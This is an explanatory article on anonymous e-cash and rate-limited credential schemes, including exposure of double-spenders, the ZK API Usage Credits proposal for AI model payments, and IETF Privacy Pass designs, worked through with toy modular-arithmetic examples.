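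In a simplified version, the tag is the user's number plus the mask multiplied by the shop's challenge. Alice's number is 14 and her mask is 3. If she spends the same coin twice, under challenges 1 and 2, the tags are 17 and 20. The bank doubles 17, subtracts 20 and gets 14, which is Alice's number. But a user with number 10 and mask 7 would also produce 17 under challenge 1, and a user with number 12 and mask 4 would also produce 20 under challenge 2. If these two users can make their serial numbers match, the bank will accuse Alice, who made neither payment.

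Bourse, Pointcheval and Sanders (2019), in *Divisible E-Cash from Constrained Pseudo-Random Functions*, found that the exculpability proofs for most earlier schemes with divisible coins were wrong. Deo, Libert and colleagues (2020), in *Lattice-Based E-Cash, Revisited*, explain that the same problem invalidates the proofs for the 2017 scheme and a later improvement. These schemes would always identify a double-spender, but they might also identify someone who hadn't double-spent. The function that produced the serial numbers gave random-looking outputs when its seed was random and secret, but nobody had shown that dishonest users couldn't choose two seeds with matching outputs.

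Deo and colleagues redesigned the serial number so that two serial numbers can match only if they come from the same user. The flaw they repaired was a gap in a proof, not a case of framing. The affected designs were far from practical because each payment took between 260 megabytes and 720 terabytes.

### When the accuser keeps the log

A developer or regulator that kept an audit log of agents' actions would, like the bank, both hold the records and make the accusation, so it could frame an honest user. No published design appears to prevent this for general logs, but the history of electronic cash suggests some requirements. Two matching entries should count as evidence only if they reveal something the log's keeper could not have produced, such as a secret tied to the principal's signature. An outsider should be able to check that evidence without trusting the keeper's database, and the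 keeper should have to present it before asking a website or an AI company for a user's records.

Such checks can also expose cheating by the authority in charge. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users log in anonymously a limited number of times. Anyone with the login records and the membership list can run its tracing procedure, which can identify a user who exceeded the limit, find no violation, or find that the manager who enrols users has cheated.

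Strong exculpability would matter for agents because software can return to an earlier state by accident. An agent restored from a backup might reuse one token, like the reset wallet in the formal game. Its principal should answer for that reuse without becoming liable for every other entry the keeper chooses to dispute.

None of these protections would work if the keeper had the principal's secret key. Chaum's customers held their own secrets, but a developer that runs an agent on its own servers might also hold the agent's key. It could then use a token twice and produce a valid proof against the principal. To prevent this, the key would have to be somewhere the developer could not use it, such as in a secure chip that requires the principal's approval for each restricted action.

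## How did later schemes replace cut-and-choose and allow n uses per period?

The 1988 scheme needs many pairs in every coin because a shop can ask only two questions about each pair. Its successors let the shop choose from a very large number of questions about a single hidden value. Two shops almost never ask the same question, so one answer at each payment is enough.

### Two points on a secret line

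Suppose that Alice's account has a secret number, 37, and that her coin contains a random number, 20. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by the prime number 101. When she pays, the shop sends a random challenge R between 1 and 100, and she answers with

T = 37 + 20 × R.

This is the equation of a straight line that starts at 37 and has a slope of 20. Bob sends the challenge 3, and Alice answers 97. Bob now knows one point on the line, but for every possible secret number, there is a line that starts at that number and passes through the same point. For example, a customer with the secret number 50 and the slope 83 would also have answered 97. Because Alice chose her slope at random, Bob learns nothing about her secret number.

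If she spends the coin again, Charlie sends a different challenge, say 10. Alice's answer is 237, which leaves 35. The bank now has two points and can work out the line:

1. The answers differ by 35 − 97 = −62, which is the same as 39.
2. The challenges differ by 7. Dividing by 7 here means multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 = 203 leaves 1. The slope is 39 × 29 = 1,131, which leaves 20.
3. Bob's answer minus three times the slope is 97 − 60 = 37, Alice's secret number.

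The shop may not use 0 as a challenge, because the answer would be the secret number itself. Alice avoids exposure only if both shops send the same challenge. The chance of that is 1 in 100 in this example, but about 1 in 10⁷⁷ with a 256-bit prime. An XOR pair in the 1988 coin works much the same way but allows only two challenges.

### Tying the line to the coin

The equation alone does not stop Alice from lying. She could put someone else's secret number in the coin, or use a new slope when Charlie asks. The bank's signature has to fix both numbers before she spends the coin, and the shop has to be able to check her answer against that signature. In the 1988 scheme, the bank relied on cut-and-choose to catch false account numbers.

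According to Petersen and Poupard's *Efficient Scalable Fair Cash with Off-line Extortion Prevention* (1997), Stefan Brands and Niels Ferguson introduced the first systems without cut-and-choose in 1993. Brands invented a "restrictive" blind signature, which lets Alice disguise the number that the bank signs but not remove the account number built into it, so the bank does not need to inspect anything. Finney (1994), who had written long explanations of Brands's and Chaum's systems, considered Brands's "far superior" because the parties exchange only a few large numbers at each step.

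Some newer blind signatures still use cut-and-choose to protect a signer who runs many signing sessions at once. Without such protection, a customer may be able to combine the sessions to get one more signature than the signer issued. One way to do this is the ROS attack, which *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) lists among the major attacks.

*Single term off-line coins* (Ferguson, 1993) introduced a coin that also uses a secret line. Ferguson extended it to n payments by replacing the line with a curve that takes n + 1 points to determine. For two payments the curve is a parabola, so a third payment exposes the customer. But *A note on the n-spendable extension of Ferguson's single-term off-line coins* (Lam, 2005) showed that a customer could overspend such a coin without detection just by reordering some of the numbers she sent to the shop. She could do this n × (n + 1)!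 times, where (n + 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n + 1, or 12 times for a coin that allows two payments. Chaum and colleagues had prevented a similar trick in 1988 by sorting the pairs. Lam's repair adds a check at payment and restricts the format of the identity.

Ferguson's extension had two other drawbacks. Alice needed n + 1 signatures from the bank for a coin with n uses, and she showed the same numbers at every payment, so shops could link her payments to one another.

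### A wallet grown from two seeds

*Compact E-Cash*, which Camenisch and colleagues first presented in 2005, removes both drawbacks. The bank signs three numbers without seeing them: Alice's secret key and two random numbers, s and t. If she wanted only one coin, s could be its serial number and t the slope of its line. To get many coins, she uses s and t as seeds for a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same seed and input, but whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. With the input 0, seed s gives the first coin's serial number and seed t gives its slope. The input 1 gives the second coin's, and so on.

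Alice can therefore withdraw a thousand coins in one step and store only the seeds, her key and the bank's signature. The whole wallet takes about as much space as a single coin in earlier schemes. Each coin has a different serial number, so nobody can link her payments.

The pseudorandom function is slightly different from an ordinary formula for a number. Its outputs are powers of a public number g:

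F_s(x) = g^(1/(s + x)).

In a suitable mathematical group, anyone can raise an element g to a power, but working out the power from the result is infeasible. In the examples below, the powers of g repeat every 101 steps, so exponents are calculated modulo 101, like the line above. Alice's public key is pk = g^sk, where sk is her secret key, so if sk is 37, her public key is g³⁷. She now puts the line in the exponent and answers the shop with g^(37 + 20R) instead of 37 + 20R.

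A variant of *Compact E-Cash* also lets the bank find all of a double-spender's other coins. At withdrawal, Alice encrypts the seed s under her own public key and gives the result to the bank. If she spends a coin twice, the bank learns a value that lets it decrypt the seed and compute every serial number in the wallet. Earlier systems gave this power to a trusted third party, who could also identify honest customers.

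### Proving a statement without revealing the reason

Shops need to check that Alice has followed these rules without learning her key or seeds. She gives them a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

For example, suppose Alice wants to prove that she knows the secret key, 37, for the public key g³⁷, where g has order 101. She picks a random number, 50, and sends g⁵⁰. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 2. Alice computes 50 + 2 × 37 = 124 and sends the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 23. The verifier checks that g²³ equals g⁵⁰ × (g³⁷)².

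Someone who didn't know the key could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but not to two. The verifier learns nothing about the key, because anyone could have invented the whole exchange by first choosing the challenge 2 and the answer 23, and then calculating an opening message that fits.

Alice must pick a new random number for every proof, because two proofs with the same random number expose her key, just as two points determine a line. If she used 50 again and the challenge was 5, she would answer 33. The two answers differ by 10 and the challenges by 3. Dividing 10 by 3 modulo 101 gives her key, 37, because 3 × 37 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 101.

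Ivan Damgård, Kasper Dupont and Michael Pedersen used this weakness to limit use. In their scheme, the user proves that she has a valid certificate, and a pseudorandom function of the current time period determines the random number in the proof. She can safely give one proof per period, but a second proof in the same period reuses the random number and exposes her. They called the problem "unclonable group identification", because two copies of a device reveal their shared secret if both give a proof in the same period. The user also has to prove that she calculated the random number correctly, which makes the scheme slow.

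### A dispenser that refills every period

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006) solves the same problem faster and allows n uses per period instead of one. Camenisch and colleagues had in mind devices such as car sensors that report road conditions. Reports that identified the sensor would reveal where its owner drove, but an anonymous sensor could flood the traffic service with false reports. They also considered online games, whose publishers might want to stop a million people from playing on one licence.

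Alice first obtains a credential from the issuer, which has her public key on file.

1. She picks a random number and sends the issuer a commitment to it and to her secret key. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding its contents but preventing her from changing them. She also proves in zero knowledge that she has formed it correctly.
2. The issuer replies with a random number of its own, and both parties add it to the commitment. The sum of the two random numbers is the seed s. Alice knows the seed, but the issuer does not.
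3. The issuer signs the key and the seed inside the commitment without seeing either. This signature is the credential.

Alice now has her secret key, the seed, the credential and a counter, which Camenisch and colleagues together call a dispenser. She needs only one dispenser, however long she uses the system. To use a token from it in period t, she does the following.

1. If a new period has begun, she sets the counter J back to 0. If J has reached n, she stops.
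2. The verifier sends her a random challenge R.
3. She sends the serial number S = F_s(0, t, J) and the exposure tag E = pk × F_s(1, t, J)^R. The labels 0 and 1 ensure that the same function gives her unrelated values for the serial number and the tag.
4. She proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed her key and seed, that J is between 0 and n − 1, and that she calculated both S and E correctly for period t.
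5. The verifier stores S, E and R, and sends them to a shared database if there are other verifiers. Alice adds 1 to J.

Alice packs the label, period and counter into a single number x and computes S = g^(1/(s + x)). This form keeps the proof manageable because S^(s + x) = g, and an extension of the simple proof above can show that this equation holds for hidden values of s and J.

### Why use n + 1 repeats a serial number

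Suppose the limit is three uses per period, Alice's seed is 36, and x = 50 × label + 10 × period + counter. For the serial number of her first use in period 1, x is 10, so the exponent is 1 divided by 36 + 10 = 46, modulo 101. This is 11, because 46 × 11 = 506, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Her serial number is therefore g¹¹. The table shows her values for two periods.

| Period | Counter | Serial number | Value hidden in the exposure tag |
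|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | g¹¹ | g²⁰ |
| 1 | 1 | g⁴³ | g²⁵ |
| 1 | 2 | g⁴⁰ | g⁶⁷ |
| 2 | 0 | g⁹² | g⁸¹ |
| 2 | 1 | g³⁹ | g¹⁷ |
| 2 | 2 | g⁵⁴ | g²⁹ |

Alice has exactly three valid serial numbers in period 1. The proof stops her from using a counter of 3 or a serial number from period 2, so a fourth use must repeat one of the three. In period 2 she gets three new ones without contacting the issuer.

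If she reuses the counter 0 in period 1, the serial number g¹¹ appears twice in the database. Her secret key is 37 and the hidden value is g²⁰, so the challenges 3 and 10 produce the exposure tags g⁹⁷ and g³⁵. The issuer calls the first tag and challenge E and R, and the second E′ and R′. It calculates

F = (E′/E)^(1/(R′ − R)) and then pk = E/F^R.

Dividing g³⁵ by g⁹⁷ gives g³⁹. The challenges differ by 7, and the seventh root of g³⁹ is g²⁰. Dividing g⁹⁷ by the cube of g²⁰ gives g³⁷, the public key that the issuer has listed next to Alice's name. Taking roots is easy here, unlike in RSA, because everyone knows after how many steps the powers of g repeat.

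The issuer can do all this without knowing any of the exponents. It learns Alice's public key but not her secret key, so it cannot pose as her afterwards. With the plain line of the earlier example, double-spending would have revealed her secret key. A rate-limiting nullifier, part of a recent proposal for paid requests to AI models, also uses the plain line.

The limit of n applies to all verifiers combined. Other schemes let each verifier set its own limit, but they count uses over the whole life of the credential. For an agent log, the 2006 version would suit a rule such as "no more than five bulk mailings a day". However, two copies of an agent that start with the same dispenser also start with the same counter, so both would use the day's first serial number, and one mailing from each would expose their principal. The copies would have to share one counter to use the full limit. Camenisch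 and colleagues offer an extension that forgives a set number of accidental repeats.

### Clocks that can unmask an honest user

Because every serial number includes the period, users' safety depends on their clocks. If Alice's device uses the same period identifier twice, it will reset the counter to 0 and repeat serial numbers. She will look like a cheat, and the verifiers will be able to identify her. A dishonest verifier might try to cause this by tampering with her device's time server. Camenisch and colleagues suggest that the device should check that its clock has not gone backwards since the last use.

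A verifier could also give Alice a slightly unusual period identifier and then recognise her by it. Conversely, a dishonest user might get extra tokens by persuading different verifiers to accept different identifiers for the same period. Camenisch and colleagues conclude that computers in a distributed system cannot agree perfectly on the time, and recommend avoiding use near the boundary between periods. Even with perfect clocks, a user can make n uses just before the boundary and another n just after it.

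### What each use costs

The slow step in these schemes is exponentiation, raising one large number to the power of another. A multi-base exponentiation calculates the product of several such powers in about the time it takes to calculate one. In the 2006 scheme, the user and the issuer each perform three exponentiations to set up a dispenser. Each use then takes 35 multi-base exponentiations for the user and 20 for the verifier. If the limit is one use per period, these numbers fall to 13 and 8, because the counter is always 0 and the user does not have to prove that it is within range.

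Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen's scheme, which allows only one use per period, takes 57 + 68k exponentiations per use, where a cheat's chance of success is 2^(−k). Camenisch and colleagues think k should be at least 20, and for some purposes 60. Each use takes 1,417 exponentiations with k = 20, which gives a cheat about a one in a million chance, and 4,137 with k = 60. As in the 1988 scheme, every halving of the cheat's chance adds work to each use. The 2006 scheme avoids this by using a single very large range of challenges.

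### Privacy against future computers

The 2006 scheme lacks the unconditional privacy of the 1988 coin. In the toy example, the exponent of g¹¹ is easy to find, and anyone who finds it can identify Alice after a single use. Dividing 1 by 11 gives 46, and subtracting the input 10 leaves her seed, 36. The seed gives the hidden value g²⁰, and removing that from the exposure tag leaves her public key. With numbers of realistic size, ordinary computers cannot find the exponent, but a large quantum computer could. Anyone who kept a copy of the database could wait for such a machine and then identify users who had never exceeded the limit.

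*Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) restores the stronger protection. As long as a user stays within the limit, no amount of computing power can link one of her uses to another or to the session in which she got her dispenser. If she exceeds the limit for a given context, such as a particular website, her identity becomes visible. The other guarantees still depend on problems that a quantum computer could solve, so a future attacker might forge tokens but could not identify past users who stayed within the limit. This is a sensible compromise for a log that someone might store for decades, because forgery matters only while verifiers still accept the tokens. The drawback is that some of the scheme's parameters grow with the total number of tokens in the dispenser, although the work per token does not.

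Lattice-based schemes would protect the other guarantees too, but most are far too large to use. Song and colleagues estimate that each login in their system requires a proof of about 314 megabytes at a security level where an attack takes around 2⁸⁰ steps, and about 758 megabytes at the more usual level of 2¹²⁸ steps. They calculate that the first lattice-based scheme of this kind requires at least 28 terabytes per login at the lower level. Song and colleagues' system also exposes over-users with a line, but the identity is the slope and the random mask is the starting point, so dividing the difference between two tags by the difference between their challenges gives the identity.

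Most of this bulk seems to come from the limit on use. A lattice-based credential without a limit can have proofs of only a few dozen kilobytes, according to *A framework for practical anonymous credentials from lattices*, although its security depends on newer, less familiar assumptions. Pareek, Gangopadhyay and Gangopadhyay (2026) apply a limit to lattice-based ring signatures, which let a group member sign messages without revealing which member signed. If a member signs more than k times, anyone can work out that member's public key.

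Youdom Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen (2026), in *Lattice-Based Rate-Limited Tokens in the Random Oracle Model*, trace the difficulty to the pseudorandom function. The general method of combining a signature, a pseudorandom function and a zero-knowledge proof has been known for more than twenty years, but no lattice-based pseudorandom function came with an efficient way for users to prove they had calculated its output correctly. Youdom Kemmoe and colleagues show that a weaker function is enough, one whose outputs need to look random only when its inputs are random. They construct such a function with efficient proofs, and it remains secure when an attacker partly controls the randomness.

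## How would exposure of over-users work for paid requests to AI models?

AI companies sell access to their models through APIs, which let a customer's software send requests and pay for each one. The customer normally needs an account and a payment card, so the company can connect every request to a name. *ZK API Usage Credits*, published by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin in February 2026, proposes a way to pay for these requests anonymously. A customer who spends the same credit on two different requests reveals a secret key and can lose her deposit. Of the published designs for AI services, this one is the most similar to the 1988 coin.

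Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and Crapis leads an AI team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports its development. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain. It can run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. In the proposal, customers make one deposit and use it for hundreds or thousands of requests, because recording a separate payment on the blockchain for each request would be slow and expensive and would leave a public trail.

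### One deposit, many tickets

Alice picks a secret key, k, and computes its hash, the output of a one-way function. She sends the hash and a deposit, D, to a smart contract, which adds the hash to a public list of members. She doesn't have to give her name.

Each request uses up one ticket, and the tickets are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nobody knows in advance exactly what an AI model's answer will cost, so each request has a maximum price, Cmax. The provider later refunds whatever the answer did not cost. If Alice's refunds so far add up to R, she may use ticket i only if

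(i + 1) × Cmax ≤ D + R.

The left side is the most she could have been charged so far, including for the new request. With a deposit of $100, a maximum price of $0.20 and no refunds, she can use 500 tickets, numbered 0 to 499. Suppose each request actually costs $0.05, so the provider refunds $0.15. After 500 requests her refunds total $75, and the limit rises to 175 ÷ 0.20 = 875 tickets. If the cost stays at $0.05, she can make 1,997 requests. She then has $0.15 left, which is less than the maximum price of another request.

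To send a request, Alice and the provider do the following.

1. Alice writes her message, M, and takes the next ticket, i. She computes a = Hash(k, i), which will be the slope of a line.
2. She computes x = Hash(M) and y = k + a × x. The pair (x, y) is one point on a line that starts at her secret key.
3. She computes the ticket's serial number, Hash(a).
4. She sends the message, the point and the serial number, with a zero-knowledge proof that her key is on the contract's list, that her deposit and refunds cover the ticket, and that she calculated everything correctly. The proof does not reveal her key, the ticket's number or her refund total.
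5. The provider checks the proof and looks up the serial number in its list of used tickets. If the number is new, the provider answers the request and signs a refund.

Crapis and Buterin take the serial number and the point from an existing technique called a rate-limiting nullifier. One point doesn't reveal Alice's key, and each ticket has its own serial number, so the provider cannot use these values to link her requests.

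In the first version of the design, Alice keeps every signed refund and proves that they add up to R. Each refund should identify the ticket it came from, and the proof should check that the ticket was hers. Otherwise she could count one refund twice, or let a friend count it too. The proposal mentions putting a unique request number in each refund, but only as a possibility.

### When one ticket carries two messages

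The message determines the challenge, whereas in electronic cash the shop picks it at random. If Alice's connection fails and she resends exactly the same message with the same ticket, she produces the same point and reveals nothing new. If she uses the ticket for a different message, she produces a second point on the same line, and anyone who has both points can work out k. The contract pays her deposit to whoever presents this evidence, including the provider.

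The provider can't frame her this way, because it would need her key to calculate a second point. But an AI agent could easily expose its principal by accident. If it adds the current time to each message, a retry under the same ticket will contain a different message and reveal the key. Two copies of an agent that start at the same ticket will also reveal the key as soon as they ask different questions.

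Such an accident could lose Alice her privacy as well as her deposit. Anyone who knows k can compute the serial numbers of all her tickets, so a provider that kept its records could pick out every request she had ever made. The dispenser that Camenisch and colleagues designed in 2006 exposes less, because over-use reveals the user's public key but not the seed that generates her serial numbers.

Exposure under Crapis and Buterin's design identifies an entry on the contract's list and the blockchain account that paid the deposit. To learn the over-user's name, someone would still have to connect that account to a person, for example through the exchange where she bought the currency.

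### A stake the provider can destroy

A customer can stay within her budget and still misuse a model, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second stake, S, which Alice deposits along with D. If the provider decides a request violates its policies, it sends the contract the request's serial number, optionally with a reason or a hash of the evidence. The contract then burns S by sending the money to an address from which nobody can recover it.

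Crapis and Buterin separate the two stakes because the two violations are established in different ways. Reusing a ticket produces a mathematical proof that anyone can check and the provider cannot fake. For policy violations, the provider itself judges whether a user broke the rules. If it could keep the stake for these violations, S, it would profit from false accusations, so the design lets it destroy S but not collect it. The blockchain records each time a provider destroys S, so the public can see how often it punishes its users.

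However, the public may not be able to tell whether a particular punishment was fair. A hash does not show what a message contained, and publishing the message could expose private information. The proposal does not describe a way to appeal. Burning the stake removes only the provider's financial motive for punishing users unfairly. A careless provider with an unreliable filter would lose nothing by burning the stakes of innocent users.

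The proposal also does not explain how the contract can take S from the right user's deposit while her identity stays hidden. The serial number does not identify the deposit. One solution might be to publish a list of punished serial numbers and make every user prove, before withdrawing her stake, that none of them is hers. The proof would have to cover every ticket she had used.

This second stake is the more relevant comparison for an audit log of agents' actions when the harm lies in what an agent did rather than how often. A mathematical proof can show that a ticket was reused, but someone still has to judge whether a message was harmful.

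### Hiding the refund total

Crapis and Buterin published the proposal on a research forum, where other developers criticised it in detail. In the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the refunds. Only the provider reports what a request cost, so it could refund too little, and an anonymous user could not dispute the amount without identifying herself. Refund amounts, like response times, might also help the provider link requests.

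He suggested fixed prices instead. Users would choose from a few maximum lengths for the question and answer, and every request in the same category would cost the same. This would eliminate refunds, and he estimated that unused capacity would add 20–40% to the cost. A later reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion put the extra cost at about a hundredfold, because similar-looking requests can require very different amounts of work. A model might need 100 word fragments of reasoning for one problem and 100,000 for another.

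Crapis responded with a different way of handling refunds. In the first version, Alice's list of refunds keeps growing, and each proof has to check every signature on it. In the second version, she keeps a single commitment to her total. One suitable type, called a Pedersen commitment, has the form

C = g^R × h^b,

where g and h are public numbers and b is a random number that hides R. To add a refund r, the provider multiplies C by g^r. The exponent of g becomes R + r, although the provider never learns R. It signs the result and returns it to Alice.

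But as omarespejel pointed out, Alice then had to send the same commitment with her next request, so the provider could link the two requests. He wrote a short simulation that reconstructed each user's full chain of requests from the provider's records alone, even though the serial numbers were still unlinkable.

He proposed that Alice disguise the commitment before each request. She can multiply it by h raised to a new random power, which changes how it looks but not the total it contains. She then proves in zero knowledge that it contains the same total as a commitment the provider signed. Crapis added this step to the revised design. A provider can still refund too little, because it still reports the cost.

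Crapis also removed simultaneous requests from the revised design for the time being. In the first version, Alice could use tickets 10, 11 and 12 at once, as long as her deposit and existing refunds covered them. With a single running total, she has to wait for one request to finish before she has the updated commitment for the next. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which often work in parallel for the same principal.

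### Users who claim their own deposits

The deposit pays for Alice's requests, and she forfeits it if she reuses a ticket. Two commenters noticed that a dishonest user could exploit this dual role.

Suppose the deposit covers 100 requests, and the provider collects its earnings after every ten to avoid a blockchain transaction for each. Alice makes nine requests. Because she knows her own key, she can then calculate two points for one ticket and use a second account to claim the reward for catching a cheat. If the contract processes her claim before the provider's, she recovers her deposit and has nine free answers. Exposing her key does her little harm if she never plans to use it again.

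The commenter who worked through this case in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion argued that the trick would be the rational strategy for an anonymous user. Another commenter had suggested locking forfeited money for some time so that the provider could claim what it was owed first, but the original specification has no such delay. Burning part of the forfeited deposit would also make the trick less attractive, but the provider would still need a way to collect its nine payments.

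The problem does not arise in the 1988 scheme, where Alice pays for a coin when she withdraws it and gets nothing for proving that she spent it twice. A log of agents' actions could avoid it too, if the issuer held the stake separately and did not pay rewards to anonymous informants.

### Do paid services need this protection?

Several participants doubted that anyone needed the system. One pointed out that a company charging for every request usually welcomes as many requests as a customer can afford. Free services have more reason to limit use. If each account required a deposit, a spammer who wanted millions of accounts would have to lock up a lot of money. The commenter suggested designing separate protocols for paid and free services.

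The ticket limit in this proposal is a budget, so someone with a large deposit can send many requests in a minute. A daily limit needs tickets that expire and are replaced each day, as in the 2006 dispenser.

A paid service must still stop customers from spending the same credit twice. A provider that checks serial numbers before answering can refuse the second request, as a bank can when it checks coins online. Exposure is more useful when several providers accept the same credits and cannot check a shared list of spent serial numbers before answering.

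Some commenters also doubted that users or AI companies would want the system. One called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that people who care about privacy will run models on their own computers. Another replied that the hardware for a leading model would cost about $50,000 and sit idle most of the time. A sceptic also saw no reason for OpenAI to adopt the system, since the company already sells credits without a blockchain. One supporter did not expect the largest AI companies to adopt it immediately either, but hoped smaller companies specialising in privacy would go first.

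A developer's team built a simpler payment system for AI requests in 290 lines of code. Customers pay once and then sign each request with the same blockchain account, so the provider can link all of a customer's requests. The developer thought most customers would accept this, and saw more need for zero-knowledge proofs when one person's money funds several agents that should not learn about one another.

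### What developers have built

On 1 October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation launched zkAPI with the Open Anonymity Project, which develops private ways to use AI. zkAPI is a working system based on the February proposal. As described in *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026), users deposit money with a smart contract, which records each balance as a private note. Alice's software proves to a server that a funded note backs her request, without revealing which note. The server gives her a temporary access key with a spending cap, and she uses it to send her prompts directly to the AI provider. When the key expires, the server deducts what she used from her private balance.

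According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), the provider sees the requests and the payment system sees the spending, but neither learns how they connect. This arrangement needs one proof per temporary key instead of one per request. The provider can presumably link requests that use the same key. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*, an earlier chat program, also uses a new key for each session, which it obtains through a blind signature.

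Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum's zkAPI Brings Private Payments to the AI Economy*, calls zkAPI experimental and suggests that agents could use it to buy services within a fixed budget. She writes that its serial numbers prevent double-spending but reveal only that someone attempted it. The launched system therefore appears to have left out the exposure of double-spenders.

Developers working on Zeko, another blockchain project, made a similar choice. They built a demonstration of most of the February proposal but left out the rate limit and the forfeiture of deposits, which they said would add complexity and make the proofs slower.

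The security of zkAPI's cryptography may also need re-examining. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It is not clear whether zkAPI relies on the same system.

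## Do the anonymous limits being built for web agents expose those who exceed them?

The main designs for limiting web agents' requests anonymously do not identify a user who exceeds the limit. The website refuses the extra request, and at most learns that it came from the same client as an earlier one. Most of this work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Engineers publish their proposals there as Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months. Several of the proposals changed or stopped during 2026.

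### Privacy Pass tokens

Privacy Pass began in 2018 to help users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses. Cloudflare kept asking them to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. With Privacy Pass, a user solves one puzzle and receives several tokens to show later websites instead of solving more. According to Mozilla, Apple now uses the protocol in its Private Relay service, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches.

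The most widely used kind of Privacy Pass token is essentially Chaum's simple online coin, a random 32-byte serial number that an issuer signs blind with RSA. The website takes the shop's place and keeps its own list of used tokens. The token contains no account number, so using it twice cannot reveal one. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (2026), an IETF draft, points out that reusing a token does let the website link the two requests.

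Cloudflare would limit AI agents by having the company that runs the agent platform control how many tokens each user can get. A user logs in to the platform, which might let them obtain 100 tokens an hour from the issuer. A platform that allows too many risks losing the issuer's trust.

Cloudflare sees three problems with this arrangement, the first of which is the amount of traffic. The client sends 256 bytes for each token and gets 256 bytes back, so 1,000 requests require about 500 kilobytes of messages before the client contacts any website. Cloudflare considers this manageable but would like the traffic to grow more slowly than the limit.

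Tokens also don't work well for a limit that applies to each website separately. If Alice's agent may make 100 requests at each site, she needs a new set of 100 tokens for every site, because two sites that received the same token could compare records and link her visits.

Finally, nobody can cancel just one user's tokens. A website that detects an attack can block the offending request, but the attacker can keep spending their remaining tokens. Those stay valid until the issuer changes its key, which also cancels everyone else's.

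An earlier attempt at the IETF to add a limit for each client did not solve these problems. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a slide presentation to an IETF research group by the designers of a replacement, explains that in the earlier scheme users' privacy depended on three parties not colluding, and clients still had to obtain each token individually.

### A serial number without an exposure tag

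The replacement, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), lets a client obtain one credential and use it at each website up to N times. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing a credential for 1,000 uses took 672 bytes of messages in total. The client can make these uses in any order, even all at once, which suits agents that work in parallel.

Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, give a formula for the serial number that accompanies each use. In the notation used earlier for the 2006 dispenser, it is

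S = T^(1/(m + j)),

where m is the client's secret, j is a counter that runs from 0 to N − 1, and T is a number that anyone can compute from the website's name and a few other public details. Camenisch and colleagues used the same formula for their serial numbers, but with one fixed number, g, in place of T.

Suppose Alice's secret is 36, the limit is three uses, and powers of T repeat every 101 steps. Her exponents are 1/36, 1/37 and 1/38 modulo 101, which are 87, 71 and 8, so her three serial numbers are T⁸⁷, T⁷¹ and T⁸. Another website has its own number U, so her serial numbers there are U⁸⁷, U⁷¹ and U⁸. With numbers of realistic size, the two sites cannot feasibly tell that the exponents match. Alice can therefore use one credential at any number of sites without letting them link her visits.

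As with the 2006 dispenser, a zero-knowledge proof keeps the counter within the limit, so a fourth use at the same website must repeat one of the three serial numbers. Yun and colleagues require the server to check for repeats. A repeat shows that two requests came from the same client but reveals nothing new about that client's other requests, because their serial numbers are different.

It also doesn't identify the client, because ARC leaves out the 2006 scheme's exposure tag. ARC's credentials don't even contain a public key or account number that such a tag could reveal.

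If two copies of an agent send the same serial number to a website, the site refuses one request and can link it to the other, but the principal stays anonymous. This makes accidents with copied agents much less harmful.

Hiding the counter makes each use larger. Cloudflare measured 288 bytes for an earlier version that did not hide it. A use takes about 1,650 bytes by the formula in the February 2026 draft when the limit is 1,000 uses. A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), still includes the counter in readable form next to the proof, which defeats the purpose of hiding it.

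ARC also requires the issuer's private key to check a credential, so the issuer and the website must belong to the same operator. Cloudflare, for example, could issue credentials for the websites it protects but not for anyone else's. A website still cannot cancel a credential after it detects an attack.

The IETF working group stopped developing ARC on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the IETF's history page for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. As with the 2006 dispenser, someone with a large quantum computer could recover Alice's secret from a single stored serial number, then compute her serial numbers for every website and match them to old records.

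The 2025 scheme by Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues resists this attack and also exposes over-users, but none of the IETF drafts discussed here uses it.

### A hidden balance that changes with each use

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the counter with a balance that the server updates but cannot see. A client spends one credit as follows.

1. It shows the serial number of its current credential and proves in zero knowledge that the server signed the credential and that its balance covers the charge.
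2. The server checks that the serial number is new. It subtracts the charge from the hidden balance and signs a replacement credential.
3. The client finishes the replacement, which has a new serial number that the server has never seen, and uses it for the next request.

The proof in the first step uses the balance written in binary. A client with 12 credits proves that it has hidden binary digits that represent its balance, here 1100, or 8 + 4. A negative balance can't be written this way. The proof makes each use take more server work than under ARC. Cloudflare measured about 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.74 milliseconds for the earlier version of ARC, and the client sent 1,867 bytes.

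A client with N credits has to spend them one after another. It spends one, waits for a credential with N − 1 credits, spends one from that, and so on (*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT*, 2026). The revised design for anonymous payments to AI models has the same limitation, for the same reason.

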